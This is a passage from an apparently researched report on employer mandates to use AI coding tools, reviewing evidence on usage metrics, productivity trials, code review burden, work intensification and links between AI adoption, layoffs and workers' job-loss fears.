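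Usage data are weaker evidence of who needs training. Someone with a low count may not know how to use the tool, but they may also have work that doesn't suit it, get results with short prompts like Maya's, or have been on leave, as the employees suing Meta were. A manager can only find out by asking, and people will answer more honestly if the answer can't hurt their rating.

### Counting without ranking people

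An employer can pursue each of these aims with less information about individuals. To check whether licences are used, it could publish the number of weekly users on each team and the share who use agents on most working days. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the second figure, which doesn't rise when an agent reads more files. If a licence sits idle for two months, an administrator can ask its holder whether they still want it, without telling the person who writes their performance review.

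Shopify's "circuit breakers" cut off an employee's access when their spending spikes within a day, and the employee can restore it if the spike was deliberate. Thawar told Gergely that the breakers had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. Used this way, individual token data can prevent waste without a leaderboard, although Shopify still displays each person's spending on an internal profile.

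To train staff, an employer could offer help to everyone and use team figures to decide which teams to ask about obstacles. If it wants to set a minimum level of use to get people started, the Chinese company's experience suggests keeping it low. Someone who has given the tool a fair trial and found it unhelpful should then be free to stop.

Performance reviews can assess the work itself. *AI-driven Software Development* recommends measures such as how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes cause failures and how quickly a team recovers from them. Microsoft's system, described in *EngThrive* (2026), combines measures of speed, ease and quality with a check that developers' experience isn't getting worse. These measures apply whether an engineer used an agent or typed every line. People can game them if managers turn them into individual targets, so they are safer as a description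 of how a team is doing.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose that companies record which task each agent session was for, so that they can compare spending on similar work. An employer could then see that Maya and Leo had fixed the same fault. But this would also create a detailed record of each person's workday, which employees who objected to Meta's recording programme would be unlikely to welcome.

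All of these designs depend on keeping individual figures away from the people who decide ratings. Amazon said usage would not count, but employees who thought their managers could see the numbers were not convinced. Employees would be more likely to believe such an assurance if managers had no access to the numbers.

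## Do the tools save work or add to it?

Counts of AI use can't show whether employees benefited from it. Dan Freedman, the Google engineer, complained of having more work and of a tool that didn't work. Either complaint could be true without the other, because a poor tool can waste an engineer's time even if nobody raises their targets, and even a very good tool can leave them with more code to check and less time to check it.

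The employers' claim that AI makes staff more productive deserves the same scrutiny. The most useful studies compare work done with AI to similar work done without it, and measure results instead of asking people how fast they felt. Some early studies of this kind supported both of the workers' complaints, but newer tools have weakened the first much more than the second.

### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

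*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in the first half of 2025 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

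Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The sample was small, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The study also tested tools that employers had largely replaced by 2026, so its result is weak evidence about the agents that Meta or Google wanted staff to use. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because executives and employees continue to rely on such impressions.

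Other early trials found that AI helped. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those they might do at work. Those with AI features finished about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was again wide. The researchers, who worked for Google, warned that the result might not hold for other tools or later versions. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, in which productivity rose by 26% on average. Junior developers made most of that gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

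Freedman had been at Google for 14 years, and the early tools helped experienced engineers like him least. That makes his complaint more believable, but it doesn't show that the tools failed his younger colleagues.

### METR's second attempt

METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were coming into wider use. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

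METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

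The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks with the most to gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

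So many experienced developers turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI that it is hard to believe the tools didn't work. But they may have overestimated how much the tools helped them, as earlier developers did.

Neither experiment tested a mandate, however. METR allowed developers to use AI on certain tasks but did not require it, so they could ignore the tool when they expected it to be useless. A mandate adds the tasks that employees would have chosen to do by hand, which are probably the ones where AI helps least. At the Chinese medical-device company that halved its quota of queries, the number of useful queries hardly changed.

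### How much of the extra code becomes software?

Many of the largest productivity figures measure how much code people write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed what happened to the code afterwards. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier.

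The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review, and a release is a finished version of the software.

| What the researchers counted | Level with AI tools, where 1 means no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
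| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers with these tools wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

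An elasticity of 0.25 sharply limits how much output extra code can add. If code and human effort count equally in a single stage of production, doubling the code while people do no more work raises that stage's output by about 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. New applications have appeared faster since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

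Because the study relies mainly on public code, it leaves out most of the internal software that engineers at large companies build. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records up to March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than those found on GitHub, partly because they are averaged over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the tools.

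The firms' finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that engineers completed, and found increases too small to distinguish from chance. Their estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that engineers were completing harder tasks instead of more of them. Models have improved since March, and firms may learn to use them better, so the gains could grow. Still, this is better evidence about the employers' case than any trial of individual tasks, because employers pay for finished work.

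### Anthropic's 45-fold increase

Anthropic reports far larger numbers about itself. In an October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, it said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as they did on average in 2024, according to the amended filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

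The 45-fold increase does not mean that productivity rose 45-fold. When the comparable increase was only eightfold, in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In a poll that March, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate of about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic suspected the real figure was somewhat lower.

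The volume of code can grow without adding anything that users would notice. Suppose an engineer adds a feature in 50 lines by reusing existing code, and an agent adds the same feature in 500 lines that partly duplicate that code. The agent's version counts as ten times the output, but users get the same feature and colleagues have 450 more lines to read and maintain. Anthropic doesn't reward its engineers for lines of code, so they have less reason to inflate the count than Amazon's or Meta's employees had. The count could still rise because generating code now takes so little effort.

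Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier version of the 90% claim and argued that the boost for engineers was much smaller than the share might suggest. An engineer who writes no code may still spend the whole day explaining what is needed, checking what Claude produced and sending it back for changes.

Some of the additional work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have been done otherwise, so the fixes made the company's software more reliable without saving anyone four years of work.

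### The employers' claims

Executives' estimates of the gain range from at least 20% at Workday and around 30% at Salesforce to Lütke's "100X" at Shopify.

The first two numbers are quite believable if they refer to how fast people write code, since they are close to the gain in Google's trial and to the rise in lines of code that Chen and Stratton found. But they are well above the increase in finished work at the average firm in that study. Salesforce may have done better than average, though Benioff would have to compare completed projects with and without AI to show it. Lütke's figure is far beyond even the 17-fold increase in lines of code on GitHub.

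Writing code also takes up less of the day than outsiders might think. The blogger Dubach cites Software.com data from monitoring 250,000 developers, in which the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI wrote all of that code instantly and perfectly, the developer would save less than an hour a day. To save more, AI would have to help with the meetings, planning and reviewing that fill the rest of the day, as agents have begun to do. The 52-minute figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it probably leaves out time spent thinking about code away from the keyboard.

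### More for colleagues to review

When one engineer produces code faster, another usually has to read more of it. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

If each member of a team submits four pull requests a week, and each request takes a colleague an hour to review, everyone spends four hours a week on reviews. If pull requests rise 2.5-fold, as they did among the GitHub developers, that becomes ten hours. The team then has to find six more hours per person, review less carefully, or let a backlog build up. A usage metric would show that everyone was using AI, but not the extra review work.

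Targets can make this worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed research and development staff a goal of doubling engineering productivity through AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests per engineer that passed review and entered the shared code each month. It supplied the tools without token budgets, and AI then wrote code faster than people could review it. If the company's engineers had matched the GitHub averages, they would have comfortably beaten the target while releasing only about a third more software.

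*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares 669 developers, before and after agents arrived in their projects, with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so agents may not have been the cause. Developers who worked with agents put in as much coding effort as before and tested their code slightly more. Their pull request descriptions grew by 77%, which could help reviewers understand a change or just give them more to read.

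Awan found no sign that developers put in less effort once they had agents. This matters for the workload complaint because one would expect a drop in effort if they had simply let AI do their jobs.

AI can take over part of the reviewing too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the company's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. This is a substantial help because expert engineers had missed those bugs, but people would still have had to find the other two-thirds. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code that Claude generates.

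### Faster work and longer days

For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) studied how AI changed the working day at an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff on site two days a week and interviewed about 40 people in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

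Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked", according to the researchers quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026). Some wrote code by hand while an agent produced another version, or ran several agents at once. Others revived tasks they had long put off, because AI could work on them in the background. Willison, who writes about his own work with AI, recognised the pattern and described the productivity boost as exhausting.

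Ranganathan and Ye report that productivity surged at first, but they warn that workloads can then creep up until people become tired, make worse decisions or burn out. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so some of the change may have had other causes, such as a busy year. Still, eight months of observation is much better evidence of how people spend their days than a survey asking them to estimate the hours they saved.

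The phrase "without being asked" complicates both sides' arguments. Amazon's Andy Jassy implied that AI would lighten work when he promised more enjoyable jobs, but employers can't assume that it will. Workers can't blame the whole increase on mandates either, since people who freely choose to use AI may also fill the time it saves with more work, and abolishing a mandate would not prevent that.

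A mandate changes who controls the extra work. An employee who revives an old project out of curiosity can drop it when the week gets busy, but the Amazon engineers who faced tighter deadlines did not have that freedom. If a manager shortens a deadline by two days because AI is supposed to save that much time, an engineer who saves only one day has to make up the other, even though the tool helped.

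### Losing practice

Some engineers fear that they will forget how to do the work themselves. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, because none of these studies tested whether programmers become worse at working without AI. METR's volunteers were reluctant to give up the tools, but that does not show they had become less able to work without them.

Remarks by Anthropic staff show why the worry is reasonable. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Both had some of the best tools available, and because they chose to work at an AI company, they can't easily be dismissed as hostile to AI. The second employee described losing track of a system, which can happen to someone whose skills are intact. That may be a more immediate danger to an employer than lost skills,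 because somebody has to understand the system when it fails.

Junior engineers may be in a harder position. They gained most from AI in the large trial at Microsoft and Accenture, but they also have the most still to learn, and finishing a task sooner doesn't guarantee that they understand it. Whether they learn probably depends on how much time their managers give them to study the code and ask questions. One Anthropic employee noticed that colleagues no longer asked each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude was faster, but the employee described each request to it as a "lost bid for human collaboration". A new engineer may learn a good deal from such favours.

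### Which complaints have better models answered?

The complaint that AI coding tools don't work is much weaker than it was in 2025. That year, 66% of developers in a Stack Overflow survey cited by Dubach said their top frustration was answers that were "almost right but not quite", and 46% did not trust AI's output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in METR's first trial, could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, and METR found that the later Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours.

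On the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model judged these results, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Many staff also thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but had since become as good. Engineers who still argue that AI can't write usable code are describing either older tools or a bad current one.

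Some employees may well have a bad AI tool, since even Google's leaders worried that their company's coding tools were behind. Progress at the best AI companies doesn't refute a complaint about a particular product. An employer that requires a tool should let staff compare it with others.

Other complaints would remain even if every tool were excellent, because managers decide how much time a reviewer gets, whether an hour spent checking a colleague's code counts towards a rating, and what happens to a deadline when AI saves less time than expected. Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies agree on norms for using AI, including deliberate pauses and doing tasks in sequence instead of all at once. Such norms wouldn't help an engineer much if their manager still expected twice as many pull requests without setting aside time to review them.

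## Were workers right to connect AI mandates with layoffs?

Workers had good reason to think AI was putting their jobs at risk, but weaker reason to blame the mandates to use it. Meta cut staff partly to offset its spending on AI, and several employers factored AI use into performance ratings, which can decide who loses their job. There is much less evidence that the tools made employees so productive that companies needed fewer workers.

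A mandate could threaten a job in four ways. It might raise output enough that the company needs fewer people. The company might record employees' work and use it to train a system that replaces them. AI use might affect the ratings managers use to choose whom to lay off. Or the company might cut its payroll to help pay for AI, even if AI takes over nobody's work. More than one of these can happen at the same company, but each should leave different evidence.

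### How many tech workers lost their jobs?

Bansal's figure of close to 400,000 layoffs since the start of 2025 is far above the roughly 238,000 that the tracking site Layoffs.fyi had logged as of about July 2026. The site counted 122,549 layoffs at 257 companies in 2025, down from 152,922 the year before, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*. The other 115,430 were in 2026, according to Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies*.

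Bansal's figure probably comes from a broader tally. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the website TradingPlatforms counted 245,000 layoffs in 2025 and 156,975 in the first half of 2026. The total is just under 402,000, and the 2026 count also matches Bansal's "over 150,000".

Most of the gap comes from 2025, for which TradingPlatforms counted almost exactly twice as many layoffs as Layoffs.fyi. Broader tallies can find more layoffs by using more sources. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) describes one that combined Layoffs.fyi with two other trackers and with WARN notices, which American employers must file before larger layoffs. These notices can include cuts that a company never publicised. But combining sources makes it easier to count the same layoff twice, for instance when a company announces it one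 month and files the notice the next. Layoffs.fyi's total is therefore the safer minimum, while 400,000 is plausible but less certain.

A third count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It records the job cuts that US-based employers announce, including some planned for years later. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the technology industry's total at 178,450 for the first 11 months of 2026, up 16% from the same period in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives about 154,000 for all of 2025.

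| Count | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech layoffs that the site logs | 122,549 | 115,430 by about July |
| TradingPlatforms | Tech layoffs worldwide | 245,000 | 156,975 by the end of June |
| Challenger | Cuts that US-based tech employers announce | about 154,000 | 178,450 by the end of November |

By Challenger's count, tech was doing worse while most of the economy improved. Announced cuts across all industries fell 41% to 692,510, although much of that drop came from government, which had cut exceptionally many jobs in 2025. In California, employers across all industries announced 21% fewer cuts than the year before. Bay Area tech workers were right to think their industry had become unusually insecure.

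Tech jobs had already been insecure for some time. The workforce data company Revelio Labs counted about 2,000 tech layoffs a month nationwide from 2015 to 2019 and around 6,000 a month recently (Nickelsburg, 2026). Revelio's chief economist said the level had been high since 2022. Employers mostly began to require AI use in 2025, so mandates can't explain the first few years of that increase.

Announcements also miss many smaller cuts. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, told Fortune (2025) that companies were moving from large one-off layoffs to smaller, rolling ones. Google's cuts since 2023 have followed this pattern.

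### What makes a job cut an "AI layoff"?

Challenger also records why employers say they are cutting jobs, and it added AI to its list of reasons in 2023. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) counts 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. In the first 11 months of 2026 the number was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

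These figures rely on employers' explanations. If a chief executive announces that AI has allowed the company to cut 1,000 jobs, the count rises by 1,000, even if the company had overhired by that many during the pandemic. The count can also be too low, since an employer that has automated some work may call the resulting layoffs a restructuring. Employers gave restructuring as the reason for 133,611 cuts in 2025, more than twice as many as they attributed to AI.

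The monthly count depends heavily on a few large announcements. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) lists 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May and 14,029 in June. It lists only about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November, though the usefulness of AI tools did not change that much between those two months. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so some of the jobs in that month's announcements may exist for several more years.

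The companies citing AI had changed too. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, attributed layoffs to AI in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), reprinted from The Hill.

Other counts use looser definitions. TradingPlatforms linked 56% of the tech layoffs it recorded in 2026 to AI, but that figure included "restructuring, automation and organisational changes" connected with AI. It could therefore include recruiters dismissed so that their company could buy more chips, even if AI had not taken over their work.

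AI-washing means attributing job cuts to AI when the main causes are different. Chief executives can be tempted to do this because saying that AI has made the company more efficient sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. Roger Lee, who created Layoffs.fyi, traces the industry's layoffs to the pandemic and the hiring boom it caused. Fortune attributed the 2025 cuts to both AI and earlier overhiring. IEEE ComSoc (2026) contrasted executives' talk of an AI-native future with the financial pressure of their spending on the technology.

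Asking which work AI has changed is one way to test an employer's explanation. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast want employers' plans to identify that work. An employer that can name the tasks and show who or what does them now has a much stronger case than one that cites only general efficiency.

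### Did higher output make people unnecessary?

Block and Salesforce both said AI had reduced the number of people they needed, but Salesforce's explanation is easier to believe.

Jack Dorsey credited efficiency gains from AI when he cut more than 4,000 jobs at Block, or 40% of its staff according to IEEE ComSoc. For Block to do the same amount of work, each remaining employee would have to do about 67% more. Chen and Stratton treated a 12% rise in finished work as the upper limit for AI agents. Even a rise that large would let a company with steady demand cut only about 11% of its engineers.

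Block may have done much better than the average firm, since Dorsey had ordered everyone to use AI daily. But a gain of 67% is so far from what Chen and Stratton found that other explanations deserve at least as much attention. Block may have been overstaffed, or it may have decided to do less. Dorsey may also have been acting on what he expected AI to do in the future.

Salesforce cut roughly 4,000 customer service roles after Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he needed "less heads", according to Founder Reports. AI could more plausibly replace people in customer service than in software engineering as a whole, because questions arrive one at a time and the company can count how many its software resolves without human help. But the figure comes from Salesforce, which sells AI agents and benefits when customers believe they can save on staff.

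Even if Benioff is right, Salesforce's case offers little evidence about mandates, because an AI agent that answers customers can replace support staff who never had to use an AI tool. Salesforce did press its engineers to use coding assistants, but Benioff said the company responded to the extra capacity by no longer hiring new engineers. A company can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave.

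Layoffs can also come before the gains that are supposed to justify them. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had said AI could soon work as "a sort of mid-level engineer", and the chief executives of Ford and Anthropic had predicted that it would displace about half of white-collar jobs. An executive who believes this may cut staff in advance. Meta planned two waves of layoffs based on what it expected AI agents to achieve. It carried out the first but called off the second, possibly because the agents had performed worse than expected.

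Workers could reasonably conclude that executives intended to cut jobs as output rose, but in most cases this had probably not happened to engineers by the summer of 2026.

### Did workers train their own replacements?

This suspicion was strongest at Meta, which began recording employees' computer use only weeks before its May layoffs. Former Oracle employees made a similar complaint. Bansal reported that they claim the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them, and that more than 600 signed a letter in April asking for better severance.

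The accusation is true of a particular layoff only if the employer recorded the person's work, used the recordings to build a system that could do a good part of the job, and then cut the job because the system could do it. This is very unlikely for Meta's May layoffs. Reuters reported in March, before the recording began, that Meta was planning large cuts, and a few weeks of mouse movements were not enough to build and test a replacement for 8,000 people. Oracle's former employees may have a better case if they trained its systems for longer, but their claim alone doesn't establish what those systems could do when they left.

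The longer-term worry is harder to dismiss, because Meta could later use an agent trained this way in its own offices. Refusing to be recorded would do little to protect an employee's own job. If one accountant opts out and 50 colleagues don't, Meta can build much the same agent from the colleagues' recordings and use it to do the accountant's work too.

Under an AI mandate, an engineer who has to use a coding assistant creates training material only if someone keeps the sessions and trains a model on them. Employees who want to know whether they are training a replacement would have to ask about those records, because the number of prompts they are required to send doesn't show how the sessions are used.

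### Can low AI use put someone on the list?

Performance ratings are the most direct link between an AI mandate and an individual's job, because this link doesn't depend on whether the AI tools are any good. A worker can lose their job this way if a manager marks them down for not using the tools and the company uses ratings to decide whom to lay off.

Some companies do use ratings this way. In February 2025, Meta dismissed about 5% of its employees, roughly 3,700 people, in what it called an effort to remove "low-performers" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some were surprised because they had received high ratings. AI use did not become a formal part of Meta's reviews until the following year, so it probably had little to do with those dismissals. But by 2026, Meta's employees had seen the company use performance as a reason for mass dismissals and then add AI use to its definition of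 good performance.

There is no proof that low AI use has cost anyone a job in this way. Coinbase fired engineers over a missed deadline, not a low rating, and Meta denies the allegation that its activity data counted against people on leave.

Suppose a company decides to cut 100 jobs from a department of 1,000 because its budget has shrunk. Its managers rank everyone and give heavy AI users a few extra points. Without the extra points, the company would still cut 100 jobs, but it would change who loses them. A worker who says "I could lose my job for not using AI" may therefore be right even if the mandate has no effect on the total number of layoffs. Under a rating quota, as in the example of the team of 20, the extra points stop protecting people once everyone complies, because everyone gets them.

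### Did salaries pay for AI?

Employers' own statements support the workers on this point. Meta said its May layoffs would help offset its investment in AI infrastructure, and Google cited a need to move resources towards AI when it made cuts in its cloud business. IEEE ComSoc also linked layoffs to AI spending across the industry. A company can dismiss an engineer to save money for data centres even if AI can't do that engineer's job and a colleague has to finish the work without it.

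The salaries saved through layoffs cover only a small part of the data centre bill, though. If each of the 8,000 people Meta laid off had cost the company $400,000 a year, a high estimate for a group that included many kinds of staff, the saving would be $3.2 billion a year. That is under 2.5% of $135 billion, the top of Meta's planned range for infrastructure spending. Layoffs can still show investors that management is controlling other costs, and they free up money each year after the first.

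A mandate adds slightly to these costs because it makes employees use more tokens. If engineers used as many tokens as Jensen Huang suggested, each engineer's AI use would cost their employer half as much as their salary. An employer could well push its staff to use AI, find the cost alarming, as Meta did, and look for savings in the payroll.

However, no company is known to have laid people off to pay for its employees' use of AI tools. Most of Meta's and Google's AI spending goes on infrastructure that serves customers or trains models, and the companies would have spent that money even if their own engineers had never used a coding assistant. The workers who blamed AI for these layoffs were largely right, but ending the mandate would have left nearly all of the spending in place.

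### What have employment studies found?

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, more people whose jobs AI can do should be applying for unemployment benefits. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an increase. Claimants in California choose their previous occupation from a list, so the researchers could sort them by "AI exposure", a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or already does. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the most exposed.

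The researchers found no surge in claims from exposed occupations across the state up to May 2026. These occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) has since extended the data to October, when claims from highly exposed occupations fell slightly on one of its two measures, from about 50,500 to 49,800 a month.

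In the Bay Area, however, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they remained high. Across California, monthly claims from college graduates in exposed jobs rose from roughly 13,000 to over 22,000 by July 2023 and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. A San Francisco software engineer who felt that layoffs were everywhere could be describing the area accurately, even though overall statewide figures were steady.

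But the timing doesn't fit mandates well. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT came out and peaked in mid-2023, almost two years before Lütke's memo at Shopify. Hyman and colleagues think the early increase probably reflected the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They find it harder to explain without AI why claims stayed high into 2026, though they don't say they have shown that AI played a part.

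They also checked whether their method could detect AI-related layoffs. At six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" cuts, claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The data leave out others, including people who quickly find another job and those whose immigration status makes them ineligible.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compared occupations nationwide with different levels of exposure to generative AI, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs.

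That result rules out a catastrophe but not substantial harm. Their estimates exclude an increase of more than about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate at which workers become unemployed for every ten-point rise in predicted AI adoption. The normal rate is around 1.1%, so their data are compatible with an increase of as much as a third for each such rise. Their layoff data also end in November 2025, before the large cuts at Block and Meta.

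Young workers may be an exception to the reassuring averages. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

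Both findings are compatible with employers keeping most of their staff while hiring fewer beginners, which hurts computer science graduates but is a different problem from layoffs. Employment figures alone can't distinguish the two, because headcount falls whether a company dismisses people or stops replacing them. The Stanford research uses records from the payroll company ADP, and its public dashboard follows the same firms over five years, TechInformed reported. Such a sample can track established employers closely but will miss hiring at new start-ups.

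None of these studies recorded whether an employer required its staff to use AI. They compare occupations by how much AI could affect them, so a software developer counts as highly exposed whether their manager demands daily use or has banned the tools. To learn what mandates do, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without them.

### Do people who use AI worry more about their jobs?

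Less than a week after the Google rally, Broadband Breakfast's *Workers That Use AI are More Concerned it Will Take Over Jobs* (2026) reported on an analysis by the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank. The analysis used a survey that was more than three years old, which the article did not mention. The findings seemed to support the protesters because they suggested that the people who knew the tools best were the most afraid of them.

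The original is Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*. Ford, the centre's chief economist, used answers from 5,145 employed Americans whom the Pew Research Center surveyed between December 12 and 18, 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Almost nobody at that point can have been using a generative AI tool at work because an employer required it.

Ford defined heavy users as those who interacted with AI at least several times a day. Pew Research Center (2023) asked, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" The question did not mention work, so in 2022 someone could reasonably have answered "several times a day" because of a voice assistant or the recommendations on a video site.

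Respondents also said whether they expected AI to have a major impact over the next 20 years on workers in general and on themselves. Among those who expected a major impact on workers in general, 59% of heavy users expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Among the other respondents, about 9% of each group did. Ford calls this personal "concern", but someone who expected AI to make their work far more interesting would have given the same answer as someone who expected to lose their job. In another analysis, Pew Research Center (2023) found that workers in industries more exposed to AI saw less risk to their jobs.

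Ford favors the explanation that using AI makes it easier to imagine its effects on one's own work. The difference remained after he adjusted for age, education, industry and other characteristics. But he concedes that he can't rule out the reverse, that people who already connect AI with their own work use it more for that reason. Nor could he separate experience with AI from having a job that is actually more exposed to it, because he had data on people's industries but not their tasks.

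More recent surveys have better questions. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026, and asked AI users, and later everyone, how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Workers who used it on the job put the chance at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Gallup found a similar pattern, with frequent users more than twice as likely as others to report acute worry in most of its surveys since 2023.

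Part of this must be because workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI also use it more. A programmer, for example, has more use for a coding assistant than a plumber does, and more reason to fear it. But Hartley and colleagues also compared users of similar age and education within the same broad occupational group. For each extra ten hours a week that people used AI, their estimate of the chance of losing their job was 3.2 points higher.

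Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Among the more fearful users, 17% used it for programming, compared with 13% of the less fearful, and 34% used it for writing, compared with 49%. Hartley and colleagues suggest that someone who watches AI do a core part of their job learns that it could replace them, while someone who uses it to draft emails sees it as a helpful assistant. This is plausible, and it fits the complaints of Bay Area engineers, whose employers wanted AI to write the code.

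Mandates could also explain the link between AI use and worry about jobs, though neither Ford nor Hartley and colleagues tested this. An employer that orders its staff to use AI makes them use it more, and may also frighten them by suggesting that it wants to do more with fewer people. Use and worry would then rise together even if the tools taught employees nothing about their own prospects. Frightened employees may also use AI more to protect themselves, as the Microsoft engineer who inflated their usage figures did. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same workers before and after a mandate, along with similar workers whose employer introduced none.

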